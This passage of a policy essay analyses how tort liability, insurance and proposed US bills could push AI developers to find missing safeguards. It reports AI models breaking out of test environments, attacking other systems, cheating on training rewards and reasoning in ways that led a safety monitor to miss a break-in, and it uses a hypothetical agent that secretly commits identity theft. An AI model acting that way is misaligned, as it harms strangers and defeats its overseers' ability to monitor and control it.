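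Device and vaccine makers need a regulator's approval before they sell most of the products in these studies, so liability gave them a further reason to be careful after they had passed a safety review. Liability might have a larger effect on AI developers that face no such review, because there may be more obvious improvements left to make. It might also work less well for AI, because developers may lack the kind of established tests that device makers had for checking whether a new design was safer.

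Leading AI developers' response to liability is hard to predict and will be hard to measure, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Galasso and Luo could compare 45 device companies, or states that passed a cap with states that didn't. AI developers sell largely the same models everywhere, so if one state made them strictly liable, they would probably change the model for all their customers, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. One company's decision, such as OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, could also change the industry average.

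Shared methods cause a similar difficulty. If a lawsuit led one developer to find a safeguard and publish it, its rivals would soon have it too. Comparing the sued developer with its rivals would then show no difference, even though the lawsuit had made every model safer. The findings about devices may also be too optimistic for safeguards that anyone can copy, because device makers can often patent a safer design.

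AI developers also release products much faster. The effect of damage caps on patents mostly appeared after five years, and Finkelstein found more approved vaccines only after the policies had been in place for at least seven. An AI developer can retrain a model within months and, on Chen and colleagues' evidence, test some ideas for a safeguard in an afternoon. It is also unlikely to hold back improvements for seven years during a lawsuit, as the device makers did, because by then its product would be worthless. But courts have not become any faster, so developers may have replaced the model that failed several times over before a court decides what they owe. Any effect on research would therefore have to come mainly from the damages they expect rather than those they have paid.

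## How AI developers and insurers have responded to legal exposure

Economists could compare dozens of device makers, but only a few AI companies have faced serious lawsuits over injuries, all of them recent, so we have only a handful of individual histories to study. These show what each company changed, when, and whether it installed a known precaution or paid to look for a new one. We can't tell what a company would have done if nobody had sued, and these companies had other reasons to change, including regulators, bad publicity and their own safety policies.

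### Character.AI

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, months after her son's death. The same day, the company introduced changes meant to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations* reports that the company also added more content moderation and better detection of conversations about self-harm. Engineers are unlikely to have built all this in a day, so the company had probably started before Garcia filed. It may have been expecting a lawsuit or responding to the death itself.

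More families sued, and on 12 December 2024 Character.AI announced parental controls and said its chatbots would direct users who mentioned suicide to a crisis line (*Character.AI retrains chatbot for teen safety following lawsuits*, 2024). The Jordan Times reported that the company had also developed a separate model for under-18s, with stricter filters and more cautious answers. That model probably took the most work, but it relied on familiar techniques.

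The biggest change came on 29 October 2025, when Character.AI announced that from 25 November it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots and would check users' ages (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). About a tenth of its 20 million users were minors. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes the company's explanation that people had asked how such chats might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". The company was close to conceding that better filters might not solve the problem. It narrowed the release instead, which is sometimes a liable developer's cheapest option when it has no safeguard.

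Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, told Bloomberg Government that the ban "doesn't change any of the incentives to design these products differently", because the chatbots can manipulate adults too. Her objection has merit, since the ban kept out the users whose injuries were most likely to lead to lawsuits but did not require the company to find a safer design for everyone else.

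The company also promised to fund the AI Safety Lab, an independent non-profit, to develop new safety methods for AI entertainment, according to MLex (2025). Of the company's responses to the lawsuits, this came closest to paying for a missing safeguard, but the funding depended on a company that was running out of money.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The lawsuits may not have been the main cause. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, largely on computing power and staff. At that rate it would lose about $100 million a year, and it estimated its assets at $50 million to $100 million. A company in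 that position has little reason to fund research that might reduce its damages several years later.

A precaution also may not outlast the company that adopted it. Two days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, 40 state attorneys general warned the court that the company's limits on minors were voluntary and that a buyer could reverse them, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). By late November, 42 were objecting to the sale of users' saved conversations. The first bidder was a company formed that month, with no listed parent or investors, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). If a buyer like that misused the conversations, the people it harmed might have no one to sue who could pay damages.

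### OpenAI, and what lawyers advise

OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT after Adam Raine's parents sued the company in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google and Character.AI to settle lawsuits alleging chatbots harmed teens* (2026). Such controls were already a known precaution, since parents had been able to restrict what their children did on computers long before ChatGPT existed.

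Defence lawyers at Arnold & Porter advise AI companies that age checks, parental controls, usage limits and crisis procedures can help with both safety and litigation, partly because plaintiffs often cite their absence. This helps explain why lawsuits have led to known precautions rather than new training methods.

The firm also tells companies to record why they made their safety decisions. This partly addresses van der Merwe and colleagues' fear that legal exposure would discourage companies from documenting dangers. But a company might write down the decisions that make it look careful and avoid awkward questions.

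AI companies have changed their products while lawsuits were still pending, whereas makers of medical devices often waited until the lawsuits ended. Withdrawing a feature, however, is much quicker than redesigning an implant. Character.AI restricted teenage users while Garcia's case was pending, even though a product's history of changes can become central evidence in a lawsuit, as K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) notes.

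### Lawsuits, regulators and publicity

Morrison Foerster (2025) suspected a legal motive for Character.AI's ban on teenagers because the ban came shortly after a lawsuit over a suicide. The timing is weak evidence because other pressures could also explain the ban. Nolan reports that the company cited questions from regulators, and that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was examining seven chatbot companies. Senators had also proposed a ban on AI companions for minors that week.

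These causes are hard to separate because the lawsuits contributed to the others. According to the Illinois Attorney General, several states began investigating Character.AI after the 2024 lawsuit over a child's death. Kathleen Farley, of the technology trade association Chamber of Progress, told Bloomberg Government that more companies might add age checks because of government investigations and the public outcry the litigation had produced. So a lawsuit can change a product even if nobody wins damages. This probably works best when the injury is shocking and easy to understand, like a child's suicide. A small increase in bank fraud would attract much less attention.

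In 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta disputed the report but announced controls that would let parents block its AI characters, according to Nolan. Bad publicity may therefore be enough to prompt the same precaution as legal exposure, although Meta was surely also watching what happened to its rivals in court.

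### Pauses and staff moves at Anthropic

Anthropic did considerably more research after its models' break-ins than Character.AI did after its lawsuits. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which describes the changes, does not mention lawsuits as a reason for them.

Most of the precautions Anthropic took were already known. It stopped cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models by outside testers, and briefly stopped its own. Before restarting, it built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape from a test, and moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger isolation. It also asked outside testers to check before every test that the environment was sealed. For several weeks it paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. Most of it had resumed by 31 August.

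Anthropic's best-known measure was moving roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. By Anthropic's own account, this was part of a campaign that began in early April, more than three months before it discovered any break-in, though ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the transfer as part of the August changes. The company also paused most new product features. It was worried that attackers would want its increasingly capable models and that its own use of agents had outgrown its controls. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

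Anthropic had taken other expensive precautions before it knew of an accident. In February it discarded three days of training because a model had learned to earn rewards by cheating. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. Anthropic also publishes security and alignment goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Its own policies therefore explain at least some of its spending, though its managers may also have had future lawsuits in mind.

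Partly because of these earlier worries, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that rewarded cheating or could be made to do so. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems, while Anthropic's ordinary models did not misbehave to the same degree. If this result holds more widely, removing such tasks from training would be a partial safeguard against agents that exceed their authority. Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause of this behavior.

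In a later assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth break-in, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. After finding it, the company searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It now thinks its models reasoned selectively about whether they were in a simulation, rather than simply being mistaken, as it first concluded. In a replica of one break-in, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic could not find a single root cause. One of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the events as not real.

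Anthropic's disclosure gives claimants useful evidence, so a company that cared only about its legal bills would probably not have published it. But OpenAI's disclosure of a similar failure prompted Anthropic's review. The review began two days later, on 23 July, according to a letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress. The office complains in the letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the break-ins.

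Expected lawsuits may still have influenced the companies. California did not sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack until November 2026, after both companies had made major changes, so any legal influence on those changes had to come from claims they feared.

### Spending on research

Several grants give an idea of what developers pay outsiders to find out:

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
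| OpenAI, February 2026 | $7.5 million | Independent research on alignment |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | $5 million | How AI affects people aged 13 to 17 |
| Anthropic | $5 million | Tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing |
| AI developers and philanthropists, from late 2023 | Over $10 million | Research and testing for advanced AI |

Business Today (2026) reports a grant to a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) describes a second, and a third comes from Anthropic. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes the AI Safety Fund, which also awards grants.

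The four grants total about $27.5 million, roughly what Character.AI lost every three months. That total excludes what developers spend on their own researchers, which could be far more. If each of Anthropic's 150 engineers costs $500,000 a year, three months of their time would be worth about $19 million, more than any single grant, though most of it would have gone on installing known protections.

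Two of the grants concern the kind of harm behind the chatbot lawsuits, so legal exposure may have influenced them, but it does not fully explain them. The researchers Anthropic funds must publish tests that any developer can use, and a company trying only to reduce its own damages has little reason to help its rivals. Independent research on teenagers could also help families who sue in the future. Concern for its reputation and a real wish for answers seem at least as likely to have motivated Anthropic.

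The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to the company, committed $25 billion in October 2025 without saying when it would spend it. According to WTOP, the foundation's causes include medical research, jobs, children's mental health and making society resilient to AI. The total is therefore almost no guide to how much will go towards finding missing safeguards.

### What insurers can reward

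Insurance can weaken a developer's reason to be careful, because somebody else pays for part of the harm. Trout lists several ways insurers can counter this, including charging deductibles, setting each customer's premium individually, monitoring customers' behaviour and refusing claims after gross negligence. He notes that in other industries, some insurers have funded safety research and spread safer technology, while others have set premiums too low to win customers or encouraged box-checking that reduced liability without reducing harm.

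Ordinary insurance policies also tend to exclude catastrophic risks, according to Trout. An AI developer could therefore be insured for routine claims while no insurer examines the catastrophic risks that most need new safeguards.

The size of the discount matters too. At 8 per cent of the policy limit, the middle of Trout's estimated range, $300 million of cover would cost $24 million a year. Suppose an insurer offered a quarter off, or $6 million, to a developer with the safeguard from the worked example. A developer that already had the safeguard would gladly spend $5 million to install it. One that still had to find it would face a $30 million project with an even chance of success, and its expected saving on one year's premium would be:

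0.5 × (6 − 5) = $0.5 million

The discount alone would have to last about 11 years to pay for the research, and developers replace their models within months. An insurer that also covered catastrophes could offer a much bigger reward, but it would have to know that the safeguard worked. It can check fairly easily whether a test environment is sealed or an app verifies ages, but it would find it much harder to check whether a model will behave outside its tests. Anthropic says that designing tests that represent real use is an open research problem, and an insurer would usually know less about the model than its developer does.

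## Statutes and bills: how lawmakers treat harms without a known safeguard

A legislature can decide in advance who pays when an AI system causes harm that nobody knew how to prevent. American lawmakers and campaigners have proposed several ways to do this since 2025, and a single case shows how much they differ.

In Weil's example, a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly steals identities. Suppose it sends phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords and other details, and steals $2,000 from each of 1,000 strangers. Suppose also that the user was careful and the developer had installed every known safeguard, but none could reliably have stopped the thefts.

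Under ordinary negligence law, the victims would probably recover none of their $2 million, because neither the user nor the developer was careless.

### Rhode Island's S 358

Weil helped design a bill for this situation. Rhode Island legislators Victoria Gu and Lauren Carson introduced it in 2025 as S 358 in the Senate and H 5224 in the House. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025), Gu says the bill addresses accidental harm, when a system does something harmful that the user never intended.

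The House text, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2025), covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million, along with most modified copies. Their developers would be strictly liable to people who weren't using the system, on two conditions:

- The system did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort (a deliberate legal wrong, such as fraud) or a crime if an adult of sound mind had done it.
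- Neither the user nor any business that modified the system intended this conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

The victims would have to prove that the agent caused their losses and that a person who sent the same emails would have committed fraud. The developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that software has no intentions. If a person acting this way would have meant to deceive, the court would presume that the agent did too, unless the developer persuaded the court otherwise. The victims wouldn't have to show how the developer should have trained the agent, so the lack of a known safeguard wouldn't affect their claim.

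The developer has two defences against strict liability: the system met the standard of care for people doing the same work, or it performed worse than the user expected but did nothing wrongful. The second defence covers an agent that wastes money on a bad advertising campaign, but neither would excuse identity theft.

This approach encourages research that negligence law does not, because it compares the agent with a person rather than the developer with its rivals. People can run a business without stealing, so the developer pays for its agent's thefts until the agent can do the same. If the $100 million of expected harm in the worked example came from conduct such as theft, the developer would have a reason to fund the $30 million project.

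The bill's reward for making a system more careful ends once the system is as careful as a person. Suppose a child runs in front of an AI-driven car, and no careful human driver could have stopped in time. A better system might have stopped, but the bill gives the developer no reason to invent one.

A more serious weakness is that a developer could escape strict liability once a danger becomes well known, because it is strictly liable only if the user could not reasonably have anticipated the agent's conduct. After the break-ins of 2026, a court might decide that anyone who tells an agent to make money should expect it to break the law occasionally. A developer could strengthen that argument by putting a warning in its terms of service. The victims would then lose their strict liability claim and have to pursue the user, who may have no money, and the developer would have less reason to look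 for the missing safeguard.

Victims must also have suffered the kind of actual harm that an ordinary negligence claim requires. Stolen savings should qualify, though courts are often reluctant to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. A person whose personal details the agent stole but never used might get nothing.

A Senate committee held S 358 for further study in March 2025, and the bill died that June, according to BillTrack50's *RI S0358* (2025).

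### The 2026 version and its opponents

Carson and three other representatives tried again in February 2026 with H 8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026). It would cover AI systems of any size and allow claims by users as well as strangers. It would also close the earlier gap for well-known dangers, because liability would no longer depend on what the user could have anticipated. The developer would be liable unless the user, or a business that modified the system, intended the conduct or caused it through negligence. If a user knew that agents sometimes break the law but supervised this one sensibly, the developer would still be liable.

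In return, developers' two defences would defeat claims under existing law as well as claims under the bill. Suppose a developer carelessly omits a cheap filter, and its medical system gives a patient wrong advice that a competent doctor might also have given. Today the patient could argue that the omission was negligent. Under H 8052 the developer would owe nothing if it proved that the system had met a doctor's standard of care. The bill could therefore weaken the incentive to install known safeguards, even as it strengthens the incentive to look for ones that are missing.

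A House committee held this bill for further study in March 2026 (BillTrack50, 2026). In a letter to the committee, Gilrein (2026), of the technology trade association TechNet, claimed that strict liability removes the incentive to invest in safety. In economic models, however, strict liability gives a developer that can pay damages an incentive to invest in safety, because it avoids paying for each injury it prevents.

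Gilrein's objection to the human standard of care has more merit. Some of a general-purpose model's jobs, such as watching millions of accounts at once, have no human equivalent. But a court could easily say how a careful person avoids identity theft. He also worries that developers who publish models for anyone to download would pay for harm from systems they can no longer control. That could discourage them from publishing, and research on a safeguard would help them only with future models.

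TechNet wants defences for developers that took reasonable care, complied with the state of the art or followed a recognised safety framework. Any of these would probably defeat the identity-theft victims' claims, because the developer had taken every precaution anyone knew of.

Chenevert (2026), writing for the Rhode Island Business Coalition, also objected, arguing that the business deploying a model often understands the dangers of a particular use better than the developer does. That supports holding a careless deployer responsible, and under H 8052 the developer is already not liable if a business that modified the system was negligent. But the argument does little to justify excusing the developer when the deployer took every sensible precaution, since the deployer usually can't retrain the model.

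### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has drafted a bill that any state could adopt, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, which would settle the argument over whether software is a product for those models. A developer could not defend itself by showing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

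A court would still use the state's existing law to decide whether a model was defective, but section 7 adds factors for it to consider in light of the state of the art. But following the state of the art "shall not by itself preclude a finding of defectiveness" if the model fell short of listed practices on human control, security and testing.

The identity-theft victims' case may therefore depend on whether the model fell short of those practices. The developer's testing and security were as good as anyone's, so they would probably pass. The victims have a better argument on human control, because the court must consider whether people had a genuine capacity to understand what the model was doing and to stop it in time. This agent hid its crimes, so the user had no such capacity. The victims could argue that the agent was defective on this ground even though nobody knew how to build one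 that couldn't hide its actions.

The developer would argue that control is only a factor and that the state's ordinary test still applies. That argument might succeed in New Jersey, where a manufacturer has a nearly complete defence if no feasible safer design existed. In California, the developer would probably have to justify its design, so the same model bill could produce opposite results in the two states.

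The bill's effect on research is uncertain for the same reason. If courts require control that works, a developer has to keep paying until it finds a way to provide that control, as it would under a deliberately demanding standard of care. If courts require only the best control available, a developer that already provides it gains nothing from further research. On either reading, the bill encourages work on supervising agents more than work on making them honest.

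The innocent user has some reason to worry about this bill. Its definition of a deployer includes anyone who uses a frontier model, even for personal purposes. Liability is joint and several, so victims can collect the full amount from any liable party, who can then seek contributions from the others. A court might well decide that the user's request for a profitable business was not a legal cause of the thefts, but the bill doesn't guarantee that.

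The bill gives business customers clearer protection by cancelling any contract that makes them cover the developer's liability. Tsalidis contends that developers routinely use such contracts, and a developer that can pass the cost of accidents to its customers has less reason to prevent them.

The victims' claims could also fail because the model bill doesn't define harm, and product liability law often excludes purely financial losses, as the European Union's new directive does.

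### The AI LEAD Act

The *AI LEAD Act*, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate on 29 September 2025, would cover financial losses. Victims could sue as a group and recover their legal fees, which matters when each has lost only $2,000. A developer also couldn't argue that it didn't design the system to steal, because the bill's definition of design includes unexpected behaviours that appear in the system.

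The bill offers two ways to claim for a dangerous design. One requires the claimant to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and, much as under section 2(b) of the *Restatement*, to prove a reasonable alternative design. The identity-theft victims have no alternative design to propose, so they would normally lose on this claim.

Victims might try an exception for manifestly unreasonable designs. The bill does not define that term, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* notes, and if courts read it as narrowly as the *Restatement* does, the exception won't cover a useful business agent. A judge or jury may also infer a defect from the kind of accident that defects ordinarily cause. An agent that commits crimes when given lawful instructions could fit that description, though the developer would probably argue that the victims still had to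 identify a safer design.

The other type of claim, strict liability, is much better for the victims. A developer is liable if its system was in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition, even if it "exercised all possible care" in the design. The victims would argue that they don't have to prove an alternative design, because that requirement refers only to claims about reasonable care. The developer would reply that nobody would then bother to prove an alternative design, and that Congress can't have meant the requirement to be useless.

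Both readings are plausible. Under the developer's reading, the bill discourages developers from looking for a missing safeguard, as section 2(b) does. The victims' reading gives developers a reason to look, although a court could still decide that a very useful agent was not unreasonably dangerous.

Ordinarily a user is liable only for substantially modifying the system or intentionally misusing it. But if the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a deployer can owe whatever the developer would have owed, and here too the definition of a deployer includes ordinary users. If the developer had gone bankrupt, as Character.AI did, the user could face a claim for the whole $2 million. Well-advised businesses would therefore prefer developers with plenty of money or insurance, which might help with the problem of developers that can't pay in full.

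The bill seems unlikely to pass soon. PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act* lists it only as introduced, and it will expire if it has not passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027.

Hawley has since made a narrower proposal. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, companies would be liable for designing agents recklessly, and users for deploying them recklessly. Recklessness is worse than carelessness, so a developer that had installed every known safeguard would probably owe the victims nothing. Prosecutors could also charge companies that know their agents are capable of crime and fail to create reasonable safeguards. It is unclear what a company would have to do if nobody knew how to create such safeguards, though a court might expect it to withhold the agent. A recklessness rule would be more lenient to developers than ordinary negligence, although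 *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes Hawley as pushing for strict liability.

Congress could also override state laws. In September, Senate negotiators discussed requiring developers to show that they take reasonable precautions, and stopping states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). If the limit on state enforcement covered private lawsuits, it could block a law like Rhode Island's.

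Other members want to make it easier to sue AI developers. Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, reports that a House Democrat circulated a draft in October that would do this. Democrats won both chambers in November, but their AI policy is still unclear, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) explain in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

### Safe harbours

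A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it follows approved practices. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that governments authorise competing private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that met their certifier's standards would be protected from tort claims when customers misused their models.

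The user in the identity-theft case asked for a lawful business, so there was no misuse and the protection would probably not apply. Ball accepts that a developer should probably be liable if its model escaped from a test and began defrauding people online. But he doesn't propose a new rule for such accidents, so the victims would have to rely on existing law and would probably lose. If the user had told the agent to steal, a certified developer would be protected even if it had carelessly made the crime easy.

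Ball argues for limiting lawsuits because they are costly and unpredictable. Courts have awarded very different sums for similar injuries, and most cases end in dismissal or settlement, so few set precedents. He writes that by the 1980s, uncertainty about liability had made insurance unaffordable or unobtainable for many businesses, including makers of vaccines and aircraft. He also cites estimates that victims receive about half of the money awarded in tort cases, compared with 85 per cent under the American vaccine compensation programme.

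Legal costs are mainly an objection to using lawsuits to compensate people. A developer that has to pay $2 million has the same reason to prevent the next theft even if lawyers keep half the money. Costs do weaken deterrence when they stop people from suing over small losses, but the remedy is to make suing cheaper rather than to limit lawsuits.

Unpredictable liability can discourage research into safeguards. A developer can't judge what a safeguard is worth if the same theft might cost it $200,000 or $20 million, and it may abandon a useful product, as chemical companies did when they stopped supplying materials for implants. A safe harbour makes liability predictable by setting it to zero, but this also removes the developer's financial incentive to prevent the harm. Fixed payments for each kind of injury would be almost as predictable and would keep that incentive.

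### California's SB 813

California considered a safe harbour and then dropped it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) described the March 2025 version of SB 813 as granting civil immunity for AI models that an approved private body had certified. The law firm Pillsbury called it a "certification shield".

An official digest of an early version of the bill, included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), describes weaker protection for developers. Courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model took reasonable care unless the claimant proved otherwise. Claimants in negligence cases already have to prove carelessness, so the presumption might have changed little in law, though a certificate could have influenced a jury.

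The bill almost certainly no longer contained the liability protection when Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. It became law as Chapter 179 on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The official digest of the signed version mentions no immunity, presumption or defence, though a digest would normally mention such a change, as the earlier one did. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, the announcement from the office of the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, doesn't mention any either.

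The signed law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up a voluntary system of independent safety assessments. By the start of 2028, a state agency must begin selecting and regulating the organisations that carry them out.

The identity-theft victims would sue under California's existing law. The developer could use a good assessment to help show that it had been careful, but a bad one could help the victims show that the developer knew of the danger. A developer that feared a bad result could decline to be assessed.

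SB 813 doesn't fund safeguards or make anyone liable for lacking them. It could still help people find them, because the agency's working groups will help identify safety standards and McNerney's office says the law will identify effective ways to evaluate AI. Better tests would give automated researchers more problems to work on.

### Whether a safe harbour can pay for research

A safe harbour based on a fixed checklist would tend to freeze current practice. A developer that had completed the list would gain no further protection by finding a better safeguard, and the new safeguard might be added to the list as an expensive requirement. Under ordinary negligence law, the developer still has to worry that a jury will find the whole industry careless, but full immunity would remove that worry.

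But a certifier could add research to the list. Ball thinks governance should encourage research on alignment and control, among other work. He also expects a private body to help developers share information without breaking competition law. That could solve the problem of safeguards that rivals can copy, because every certified developer could pay towards the same project.

Developers will agree to this only if the protection is worth more than the research. Take the four developers that each expect to cause $100 million of harm, and the $60 million project with an even chance of finding a safeguard that all of them could use. Suppose a broad safe harbour covered accidents as well as misuse, and each member had to contribute $15 million and install any safeguard the project found for $5 million. Membership would cost each developer, in millions of dollars:

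15 + 0.5 × 5 = 17.5

A voluntary safe harbour can require expensive research only if it also removes a large liability. A strictly liable developer would pay $17.5 million for membership to avoid $100 million in damages. But a careful developer under negligence law owes no damages, so it would stay out if membership saved it only $5 million in legal fees and mistaken verdicts.

Even then, strangers would bear an average of $60 million in harm from each developer's system, because the project might fail and the safeguard would be incomplete. The developer would have no financial reason to pay for a second project or to narrow its release. A certifier would have to require those things too, and it can check a developer's spending more easily than the quality of its research. Competition between certifiers could make this worse if developers choose the least demanding one. Ball's proposal includes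 measures to prevent that.

### The identity-theft case under each text

| Text and status | Who pays | What the victims must prove | Does the state of the art excuse the developer? | Research rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island S 358 (died in 2025) | The developer, if the user and any business that modified the agent neither intended nor could have anticipated the thefts | The agent caused their losses, and a person acting the same way would have committed a legal wrong | No | Making agents as careful and law-abiding as people |
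| Rhode Island H 8052 (held for study in 2026) | The developer, unless the user or a business that modified the agent intended the thefts or caused them through negligence | The same | No | The same, for AI systems of any size |
| Future of Life Institute model bill (not law) | The developer, and possibly the user, if the state's law covers financial losses | The agent was defective, perhaps because nobody could see and stop what it was doing | Not by itself, if the agent fell short of the listed practices | Mainly ways to supervise agents |
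| AI LEAD Act (not passed) | The developer if the claim succeeds, or possibly the user if the developer can't pay | A safer alternative design or, on a broader reading, only an unreasonably dangerous defect | Probably, if they need an alternative design | Little, unless courts adopt the broader reading |
| Ball's safe harbour (proposal) | Probably nobody, so the victims bear the loss | Whatever existing law requires, usually carelessness | Usually, in a negligence claim | Whatever the certifier requires |
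| California SB 813 (in effect from January 2027) | Anyone liable under existing California law | Carelessness or a defective design | It helps in a negligence claim but may not defeat a design claim | None directly, though better tests could help |
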